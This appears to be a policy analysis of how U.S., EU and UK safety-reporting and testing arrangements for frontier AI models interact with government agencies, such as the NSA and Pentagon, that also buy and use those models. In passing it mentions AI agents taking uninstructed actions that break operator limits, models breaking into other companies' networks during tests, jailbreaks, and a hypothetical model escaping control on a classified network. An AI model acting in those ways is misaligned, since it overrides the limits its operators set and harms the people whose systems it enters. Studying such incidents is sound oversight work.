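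In March 2026, CAISI partnered with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to establish ways of evaluating AI systems, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The partnership could give CAISI's tests more influence. CAISI can't forbid a release, but a developer would care about a bad result that might cost it federal sales. The partnership could also make CAISI more cautious, since criticizing a model might disrupt a purchase that another agency wants. Which effect is stronger depends on whether buyers receive CAISI's findings and have to consider them.

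Testers and buyers are also less separate than they appear on an organization chart. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in the center's tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS, an interagency group on AI and national security. When the Commerce Department set up that group in November 2024, its members included the NSA and the CDAO, the office that signed the defense contracts eight months later. A developer that shares a dangerous model with CAISI may therefore be showing it to people from agencies that would like to use it.

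Outsiders have little chance to check how the center handles these roles. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The center may also lack the means to do its first job thoroughly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Gold (2026), *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the center has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. A center with fewer resources than the developers depends on their cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them whether or not the government is a customer.

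### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI development (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The nearest thing to a federal system for capability reports is the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave three officials 60 days to set the system up: the secretary of the treasury, the secretary of defense acting through the director of the NSA, and the secretary of homeland security acting through the director of CISA. The Commerce Department, which has most of the government's experience testing frontier models, had only a consulting role.

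The officials had to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model." The benchmark doesn't cover biological or chemical dangers, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, even if its developer found it alarming.

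They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help officials select the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," which may be well before the public gets it. The word "other" suggests that the drafters also saw the government as a trusted partner, with first access to the product. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and "use." The requirement on use could mean that the NSA may test a model during those weeks but not use it for intelligence work, or it could be looser. The order leaves this to the framework, which the White House has not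 published.

The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials conclude on the 29th day that the model is too dangerous to release. They may try to persuade the company, but the order doesn't let them extend the period or attach conditions. Under the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The order doesn't require incident reporting.

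The administration justifies this light approach in the order's opening lines, arguing that the United States leads in AI because of its industry's talent and "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds the aims of strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but postponed the signing because he disliked parts of it, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine compared the two versions and found only one substantive difference: the earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30.

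That history fits a government worried about slowing its industry down better than it fits an order shaped by the agencies' desire to use the models. An agency that wanted early use of them would have preferred the longer period.

### Who sets the standard and who applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order has the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a given model meets it. She argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. She also criticizes the order for giving no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserves early access. She proposes bringing in outside assessors and having NIST publish the criteria.

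The order's wording is less clear than the criticism suggests. It tells officials to assess models and "determine the threshold" for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. For individual models, the order says only that developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs qualify. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) reads the text as Liu does, and it would be odd for anyone but the NSA to apply a secret standard that the NSA had written. But the unpublished framework may have settled the matter differently.

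Secrecy is defensible because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and a detailed cyber benchmark would reveal to attackers which skills the government fears most. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible or noticing when it changes. Cooley contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the classified process may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. The firm also asks whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

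*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, tells companies that taking part may help them build credibility with national security agencies and influence who the trusted partners are. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to notify the government. That should produce more notifications, which is good for oversight, but it also encourages developers to treat notifying as part of the sales effort. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026, while the companies worked with the White House on confidential safety measures, they were also pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. Nothing in the article suggests that either side traded one for the other.

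### An intelligence agency as recipient

The NSA (2026) describes its work as both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Signals intelligence means collecting other countries' communications, often by getting into their networks, while cybersecurity means keeping others out of American networks. The agency had both jobs long before it worked with AI models. The tension between them is manageable for most products, because a report about a danger contains little that the intelligence side can use. But the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures the ability to break into computers, which matters to both jobs.

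That makes the NSA the clearest case of a recipient that is also a user. The same ability makes the model both dangerous and useful to the agency. A hospital regulator that used an AI model for its paperwork would also have some interest in keeping it, but that use would be unrelated to the danger under review.

At an event in August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency was talking to leading developers to get "access to all the models." ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the talks were meant to carry out the White House's testing program, and that the agency was under pressure to acquire and field the technology more aggressively as models improved. Access could mean using a model on the developer's servers, running it inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba promised that humans would "double-, triple-check" the results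 and keep the agency within the law. He didn't name the companies or confirm that the NSA had received any unreleased model.

His words don't prove that the agency would be lenient with a dangerous model, since anyone running a testing program would also need and ask for access to all the models. But it is unusual that the agency wanted access for both purposes at once. It was also already using such models. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, which shows that the White House can take a model away from an intelligence agency that wants it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September, the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would let analysts do in much less time what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

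As a user of the models, the NSA may favor a low threshold for designating them as covered. Designation opens the 30 days of early access, so a low threshold would bring the agency more models sooner. The temptation to be lenient comes later, when officials know what a model can do and have to decide whether to press the developer to hold it back. Even then, the agency might be happy to see the model withheld from everyone else.

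One exclusion fits this pattern, though it probably has another cause. In August the White House told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The gap is strange from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. The NSA loses little, since it can download the model too. But the White House made the decision, and it may have wanted to avoid burdening companies that release open models.

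Under a charter the White House published in 2017, several government agencies already weigh together whether to tell a manufacturer about an individual software flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Critics have long complained about the procedure's secrecy and the NSA's central role in running it, but its rules do require someone to argue for disclosure. Executive Order 14409 contains no similar procedure for models, where a single decision may involve thousands of flaws.

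### The order to adopt models "without delay"

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay." It gave them 120 days to speed up purchasing, so that their employees would no longer have worse models than the public does.

The memorandum also requires the director of the NSA, together with other officials, to form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology. These may include joint tests, help with vetting the companies' employees, and better security for data centers. He must also help set up exchanges through which agencies share models for their missions, and submit standard methods for testing the AI systems that national security agencies use. The same official thus helps decide which models need a closer look, protect the companies that make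 them, and spread the models through the government. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the adoption tasks have deadlines and visible results that careful checking lacks.

The memorandum also sets safety conditions for the AI systems the government buys. Agencies must test the systems they adopt and ensure that they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." No agency may use them for unauthorized surveillance. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies are to end its contracts as far as the law allows, a penalty with no close equivalent in American AI safety law. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, and must report each one to the White House in writing.

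But the same threat protects the supply of models. The memorandum calls on agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system their staff depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval." This is understandable, since a soldier shouldn't lose a tool in the middle of an operation because a supplier has changed its mind. But if a developer discovered that a model was dangerous and wanted to withdraw it everywhere, it could withdraw it from commercial customers at once but would need the consent of the national security agencies to withdraw it from them. Whether the developer's precaution took effect there would then depend on the agencies' need for the model.

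The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" also reflects a user's concerns. It covers dealing with poor performance, lost or leaked data, malfunctions and attacks on the system, but does not clearly cover cases where a model worked as its operator intended and hurt someone else.

### Powers on paper

The table sets out the six arrangements. The last two columns, on the recipient's powers and its other work, matter most here.

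| Rules | Who reports | What, and by when | Recipient | Power to stop, delay or fine | Recipient's other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical incidents within 15 days; large developers' internal-use risk summaries, normally every three months | California Office of Emergency Services | Can't stop or delay; attorney general can seek $1 million per violation | Disaster and cyberattack response |
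| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Can't stop or delay; attorney general can seek $1 million, then $3 million | Department supervises banks and insurers |
| EU AI Act | Makers of models with systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of meeting the condition; serious incidents without undue delay | AI Office of the European Commission | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Promotes the use and development of AI |
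| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Models for testing before and after release | CAISI | None | Industry's main contact; works with the government's purchasing agency |
| UK AISI | Developers that agree | Models for testing, on agreed terms | UK AISI | None | Its department promotes AI in public services |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Covered models for up to 30 days before release to other partners | Federal agencies, with the NSA in a central role | None in the order | NSA gathers intelligence and defends networks |

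On paper, the recipients with the closest ties to the models' users have the least power over the developers. This should limit the damage a conflict of interest can do under Executive Order 14409, because an agency can't misuse a power to block that it doesn't have. It can still stay silent, keep a finding from other agencies, or fail to press a company that would have listened.

Governments' legal powers are a poor guide to what they do, however. Executive Order 14409 gives officials no authority to stop a model, yet about ten days after Trump signed it, his administration had Anthropic suspend access to one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider that episode alongside the voluntary order, because the episode may affect whether companies cooperate. Conversely, the European Commission might hold its power to withdraw models for years and never use it. One would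 need to see officials' decisions, not just the AI Act, to learn how they weigh a danger against the harm to businesses that would lose a useful model.

A voluntary system also doesn't reveal which developers have not taken part. If few developers take part in the federal reviews, the agencies might respond perfectly to every report and still miss the most dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service lists low participation among the possible gaps, along with narrow criteria and a review period that may be too short.

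### Exemptions for defense and federal contracts

California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Suppose a model runs on a classified military network, escapes its operators' control and injures someone. If the contract forbids the developer from revealing what happens on that network, the developer can't obey both the contract and the law, so it doesn't have to report the incident to California.

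The word "strictly" should keep the exemption narrow. A contract with no terms on state reporting creates no conflict, and a developer can't escape its duties for the commercial model by selling a version of it to the Pentagon. But the federal government writes much of the contract, so an ordinary confidentiality clause can determine how much a state regulator learns about the federal government's use of a model, even if neither side intends that.

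SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains another exception, for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." A developer assessing its models' dangers for California doesn't have to consider what a federal agency might lawfully do with them. State lawmakers had good reason to avoid a fight over whether California can supervise the armed forces, but the exception leaves out of the reports the uses that a federal recipient would judge least impartially.

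The law could also send more reports to the federal government. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its requirements for incident reports are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers could then choose to follow the federal requirements instead, which need not include a report to the state. If the federal government built such a system around its defense agencies, reports could go to a recipient with a large stake in the models instead of one with little stake.

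The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, such as a system built only for a defense ministry. This exclusion applies whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. A model on general sale in Europe remains subject to the Act even if an army also uses it, so its developer must still report serious incidents.

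The military exclusion may not cover the model inside such a system. It mentions only AI systems, while the Act's exemption for scientific research mentions both systems and models. A lawyer could therefore argue that the developer keeps its duties for the underlying model, though the developer could reply that it never placed the military version on the European market. The answer would matter a great deal if the military version had weaker safeguards than the commercial model.

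Executive Order 14409 imposes no obligations, so it needs no military exemption, but its review period has a similar gap. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to other trusted partners, so if a developer builds a model for a single agency and never releases it to anyone else, there is no date to count from. The only government check is then whatever testing that agency does itself.

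### Changes since October 2026

In the autumn, incident reports began to move toward the agencies that use the models. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on what to do when an AI agent goes out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the limits its operator set. An incident doesn't have to kill anyone or cost a billion dollars, so the guidance covers much more than SB 53 does, including near-misses. An action that an attacker tricked the agent into taking doesn't count, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

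After making any legally required reports, developers should voluntarily tell CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what happened. The new names follow from a September 29 executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, though the order also asked for a proposed new definition within 60 days. A new definition could change which products fall under existing laws, but only if Congress adopts it.

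As a user, the NSA has reason to take most incident reports seriously, and it has the skills to work out what went wrong. Having two recipients also helps, because CAISI would know if the NSA had received a serious report and done nothing.

The voluntary guidance appeared in the same week as the Super Intelligence Force's warning against late reports. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has also chosen Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build a federal reporting system. The system is to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Michael's department signed contracts with four of the leading developers, so unless he places the system elsewhere, a major customer will design the channel through which its suppliers report their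 failures.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force discussed no new laws or rules, but it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Part of the report will cover control of the models and accountability. The force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

Most of the other new arrangements leave the checking to the companies. Six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump on September 29, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he called the approach "self-policing." The companies later agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord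 on Thursday*. Outside auditors don't share the government's interest in using the models for intelligence work, but they have a financial conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges or settle. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation," according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A case against a developer could pass through a group that also advises on keeping regulation light, even though the Justice Department has no particular need for that developer's models.

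## What the contracts and government versions of models show

OpenAI was the first of the four developers to sign with the Pentagon. In June 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for office work and combat, and launched a division called OpenAI for Government, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Anthropic, Google and xAI received matching awards on July 14. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made all four awards. Its mission is to speed up the department's adoption of AI, so the two-task problem that Holmström and Milgrom described is likely to arise there.

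The companies signed "other transaction agreements," contracts that fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. These agreements are hard for outsiders to follow. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that they don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google's public sector arm and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The notice doesn't name xAI, but by elimination AIQ Phase must hold the xAI contract.

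### What the companies agreed to do

For more than a year, the public knew little about the contract terms beyond the press releases. In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to the article, the companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The uses range from logistics to intelligence and combat. The prototypes later became the basis for tools on the department's classified networks.

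Under all four contracts, the department and the companies also exchange information. The department may brief the companies on military missions and threats, give them datasets for testing models on defense tasks, and show them its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans, report how their models perform, and predict where the technology is heading. Google also briefs officials on how adversaries use AI and leads seminars on "responsible AI." Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the department in tabletop exercises, which are game-like simulations of real situations.

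Much of this is to be expected. A company can't build a useful tool for an army without knowing what the army does, and the exercises may help both sides in a real emergency, if only because officials will know whom to call. But a developer that advises a customer on how to adopt AI has an interest in what the customer decides. If the department follows the advice and then learns that one of the developer's models is dangerous, it would have to reconsider its own plans to act on the warning.

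Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies were "far more closely integrated" into the department's AI work than people had understood.

### Risk forecasts for a paying customer

One service in the contracts comes close to a safety notification. The companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models. The stated reason is that developers know what is coming next and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

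A forecast under this clause could contain the same finding as a capability report, for example that a developer's next model will probably be able to break into well-defended networks. But state law requires developers to send California summaries of catastrophic risk and specifies what they must cover, whereas the Pentagon buys the forecast along with the model it describes, and wants to know what matters to a military user.

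The payment itself probably does little harm. The Defense Department describes the agreements as "fixed amount," which suggests that a developer doesn't earn more by predicting less danger. The hope of further business is a greater temptation. The 2025 prototypes led to agreements for classified networks in 2026, and a company that wanted such an agreement had reason not to alarm the department about its products. It had less reason to play down the dangers of foreign AI, because worry about those may lead the department to buy more American AI.

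Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar complaint to The Intercept. She said the risk forecasts developers have offered so far contain little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether their makers were fit to help design the guardrails. She considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of their own products, and thinks independent assessments would serve the public better.

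Independent assessors, however, usually can't examine a model that its developer is still planning or training, so only the developer can say much about it. The developer's forecast can reach the department months before any capability report would, in time to repair exposed systems. A contract also gives the department some influence over the quality of the work, since it can ask for more detail or decline to renew. The government can still test the model independently after buying a forecast.

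The disagreement depends largely on whether the buyer can tell a good forecast from a bad one. The department had recently halved the office that oversees the operational testing of new systems, Khlaaf said in an interview that appears in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. This weakened the department's ability to judge forecasts, because with fewer testers it has to take more of what a supplier tells it on trust. Khlaaf added that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department had allowed for the four contracts.

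The Intercept's account mentions no duty to pass the forecasts on to CAISI or Congress. Officials could share them anyway, but if they didn't, a serious warning might reach only the people whose job is to put the model into use.

### How much money the government committed

The $200 million figure is a *contract ceiling*, the most each agreement may pay. The July 14 notice lists an *obligation*, the sum the government has actually committed, of $1,999,998 for each of the three companies, about 1 percent of the ceiling. OpenAI's obligation was the same. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that the full $800 million wasn't guaranteed.

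At the end of March 2026, *HQ08832590012*, an entry on the federal contract-tracking website HigherGov, still showed $2.0 million in total obligations to OpenAI. The government had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. Yet a month earlier OpenAI had signed an amendment to put its models on classified networks, a much bigger job than a prototype. Either the department was paying for that work in some other way, the record was out of date, or OpenAI was doing the work for almost nothing.

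HigherGov's entries for the other companies, Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*), are older. Both date from August 2025 and show only the first $1,999,998.

The public record also omits some purchases and makes others hard to find. Poulson, a journalist who writes about military technology, drew attention to a $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provides "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command. Hardly anyone had written about the contract, which is worth about 75 percent more than the amount the CDAO obligated to OpenAI. Cyber Command carries out military operations in computer networks, and one officer has led both it and the NSA, the agency at the center of the reviews under Executive Order 14409. Poulson attributes the lack of coverage partly to changes to the government's contract database, which began to require a login in early 2026. Published totals are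 therefore a minimum, and they would also leave out classified spending and any model that reaches an agency inside another company's product.

The government normally obligates less than a contract's ceiling. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts dated between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. The government had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, or about 8 percent. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value. The 1 percent visible for the frontier developers is low by comparison, although their contracts were also newer than many in the sample.

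### Who depends on whom

Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement. If the department spent the full $200 million, each developer would receive $100 million a year. The table compares that sum with the developers' revenue. OpenAI's figure for June 2025 comes from Breaking Defense. Its full-year figure and Anthropic's figure for February come from Dubach (2026), *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Figures for the other two come from a Financial Times report that Poulson cites.

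| Developer | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at signing in June 2025 | $10 billion a year | 1.0% |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.1 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion a year | 1.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion a year | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | $19 billion a year | 0.5% |

The obligated amounts are far smaller than the ceiling. With annual revenue of $10 billion, OpenAI took in $2 million in less than two hours. Even the ceiling is a very small sum for Google, whose parent is one of the largest companies in the world.

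Defense contractors depend far more on government revenue. Dubach gives the government's share of revenue as 92.5 percent for Lockheed Martin and 53.7 percent for Palantir, a data analytics company. Such companies can't afford to lose their main customer. Anthropic could afford to lose the government's business, at least for a while. Its annualized revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and March 2026, while it was quarreling with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models.

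The case of xAI is less clear. It was two years old when it signed, so $100 million a year may have meant more to it than to the others. Elon Musk's other companies also have a lot to lose. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that his businesses had won more than $38 billion in government contracts over the years, and that in June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel them all. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since absorbed xAI, so a dispute over the safety of xAI's Grok model could now put the launch business at risk as well.

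Dubach, a commentator on economics, expects the other developers to become more dependent too, though he is less sure how soon. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Work on classified networks requires employees with security clearances, which take an average of 243 days to process, so a company that already has cleared staff has an advantage it won't want to waste. The clearance requirement also limits the government, which can't quickly replace a supplier if few others have cleared staff.

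In early 2026 the government's dependence was easier to see than the developers'. Claude was widely used in the Pentagon because Anthropic had combined it with software from Palantir, which already had approval for classified work, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Few other models were available in classified settings, and when the relationship with Anthropic broke down, the Pentagon had to find replacements. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later told CNBC that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible.

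Having several suppliers helps when a bad safety report concerns one company's model, but much less when all the leading models have the same problem. If all of them could be tricked into leaking secrets, for example, the department would have to restrict them all at once or accept the risk.

### Models for a dollar or less

While the Pentagon was signing contracts with high ceilings, other agencies were getting the models almost for free. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that Anthropic was offering two versions of Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. GSA reached an agreement on Google's Gemini for Government later that month. In September, xAI offered Grok at 42 cents per agency, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far.

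A company that charges a government 42 cents is not trying to make money on the sale. The developers presumably wanted users to get used to their products and pay more later, a common strategy in the software business.

The price an agency pays for a model hardly affects its conflict of interest. An agency whose staff rely on a model every day would lose as much if the model were withdrawn whether it had paid one dollar or ten million, so spending records would not show that dependence. An agency that pays only a dollar may also be a weaker enforcer, because threatening to withhold the payment would put no pressure on the developer. It could still stop using the model, but that would hurt the agency too.

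Because the offer covers all three branches, staff in Congress and the courts could now become users of the models too. Congress is supposed to oversee how the executive branch handles safety reports, and the courts may have to settle disputes about them.

### Eight suppliers for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on its classified networks. Oracle soon joined the list. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "lawful operational use" and that the department didn't immediately respond to a question about the financial terms.

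Two months later, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had provided no details of the contracts beyond that phrase, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical.

The companies' agreements may not all have the same terms. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced in early March. A person familiar with one company's agreement told reporters that it calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission. According to a report carried by Rappler, Google's agreement amends its existing contract and reportedly gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, although Reuters couldn't verify this. A developer can submit a safety report without a veto over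 military operations, but it might need a similar power to make the department stop using a model the developer had found to be dangerous.

Warren also asked how the department had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the startup with backing from Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection plans to make open-source models, and Michael has described American open-source models as a priority in the competition with China. That priority gives the department a stake in the company's success before there is a product to test. If Reflection's first model turned out to be dangerous, restricting it would also set back the policy of building an American alternative.

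The department cited usage figures as evidence that its adoption of AI was going well. In five months, more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Warren objected that these figures measure only quantity. Focusing on results that are easy to count, as these are, can also lead to less checking.

### Britain's agreements

The British government has partnered with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind through memoranda of understanding, and UK AISI needs the same companies' consent for its tests. If the institute published a harsh finding about one of them, the ministers who oversee it would have to consider how that might affect the government's other plans with that company.

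Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes a large agreement between the UK government and Google to replace decades-old computer systems, such as those in police forces and National Health Service trusts, with help from Google DeepMind's experts. Under the agreement, Google will also train public servants in digital skills. The government secured a ban on the use of its data to train Google's models, which is a useful protection and shows that a public customer can bargain. But the ban doesn't determine what happens if UK AISI finds a dangerous capability in a Google model.

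### What makes a government version different

A government version may differ from the public product in where it runs or how it behaves. ChatGPT Gov differs mostly in where it runs. Agencies run it in Microsoft's cloud, including a part reserved for government, and get extra tools for managing their users. Gemini for Government combines Google's models with its cloud services. An agency should be able to learn a good deal about products like these from a safety test of the ordinary model, as long as the underlying model is the same.

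That is less true of models adapted for military or intelligence work. OpenAI offered the Pentagon custom national security variants along with ChatGPT Gov, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. When xAI launched its government business in July 2025, it promised national security customers custom models that would run in classified environments with support from engineers with security clearances. A week earlier, an update had led the public version of Grok to post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler."

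Reason, citing the technology site The Verge, notes that Anthropic's Claude Gov models have "looser guardrails" than the public Claude. Anthropic has published a constitution for the public model, which sets out the values it wants Claude to follow, but it has not published the modified constitutions for its government models.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The released papers include a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" as work OpenAI would do for the department. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that this version defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates." OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

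An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with the company.

The government's lawyer was less consistent. The lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and promised the correct one, with no date. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, as it tells its readers.)

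None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the phrase. Agencies do release the wrong papers by mistake, and OpenAI would be reckless to issue such a flat denial if the signed contract might later come out. But the version that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading, and the government blacked out all the text below it, so outsiders can't check whether the hidden text means much the same thing in other words. OpenAI's own account does confirm that the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

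The department may have had good reasons to ask. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Most people would want it to decline, but an air force planner needs a tool that will do such work when it is lawful. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also have meant fewer refusals of tasks that the department's trained staff are allowed to do, with other safeguards left in place. The document doesn't define the tasks, so both readings are possible.

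On either reading, the department's interests differ from those of a neutral recipient. Developers rely on refusals to keep the public from misusing dangerous capabilities. In a capability report, a developer may well argue that a model that can help with a cyberattack is safe to release because it refuses to. Officials who regard refusals as a defect in their own version may be poor judges of that argument, or they may hold the public release to a stricter standard than the version they use.

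### Whether public safety documents cover these versions

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. The card for a public model is a useful but incomplete guide to a government version. If both versions share the same underlying model, the card's findings on skill at hacking or biology should largely apply to the government version, but its results on refusals won't if the developer has changed how that version responds.

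The same problem affects the safety frameworks in which developers set out when a model is too dangerous to release. If a framework relies on safeguards to make a capable model acceptable, the developer needs to reassess the model when a customer gets a version with weaker safeguards. The companies may well do this, but outsiders can't confirm it. OpenAI's contract has a section on testing its national security models, so the results presumably go to the customer. xAI may have published little that a government version could be compared with. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the company "has released startlingly little documentation" on its values.

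OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) offers one assurance, that the company will send engineers with security clearances to help the government and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop." The amendment of February 27 confirms the part about engineers and allows the military to station them with combatant commands. This could matter a great deal for incident reports, because if a model does something dangerous on a classified network, OpenAI's staff may see it, and the company could then fix the fault in its other models too. It is unclear how much the safety researchers can see and whom they may tell. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, which left its claims impossible to verify.

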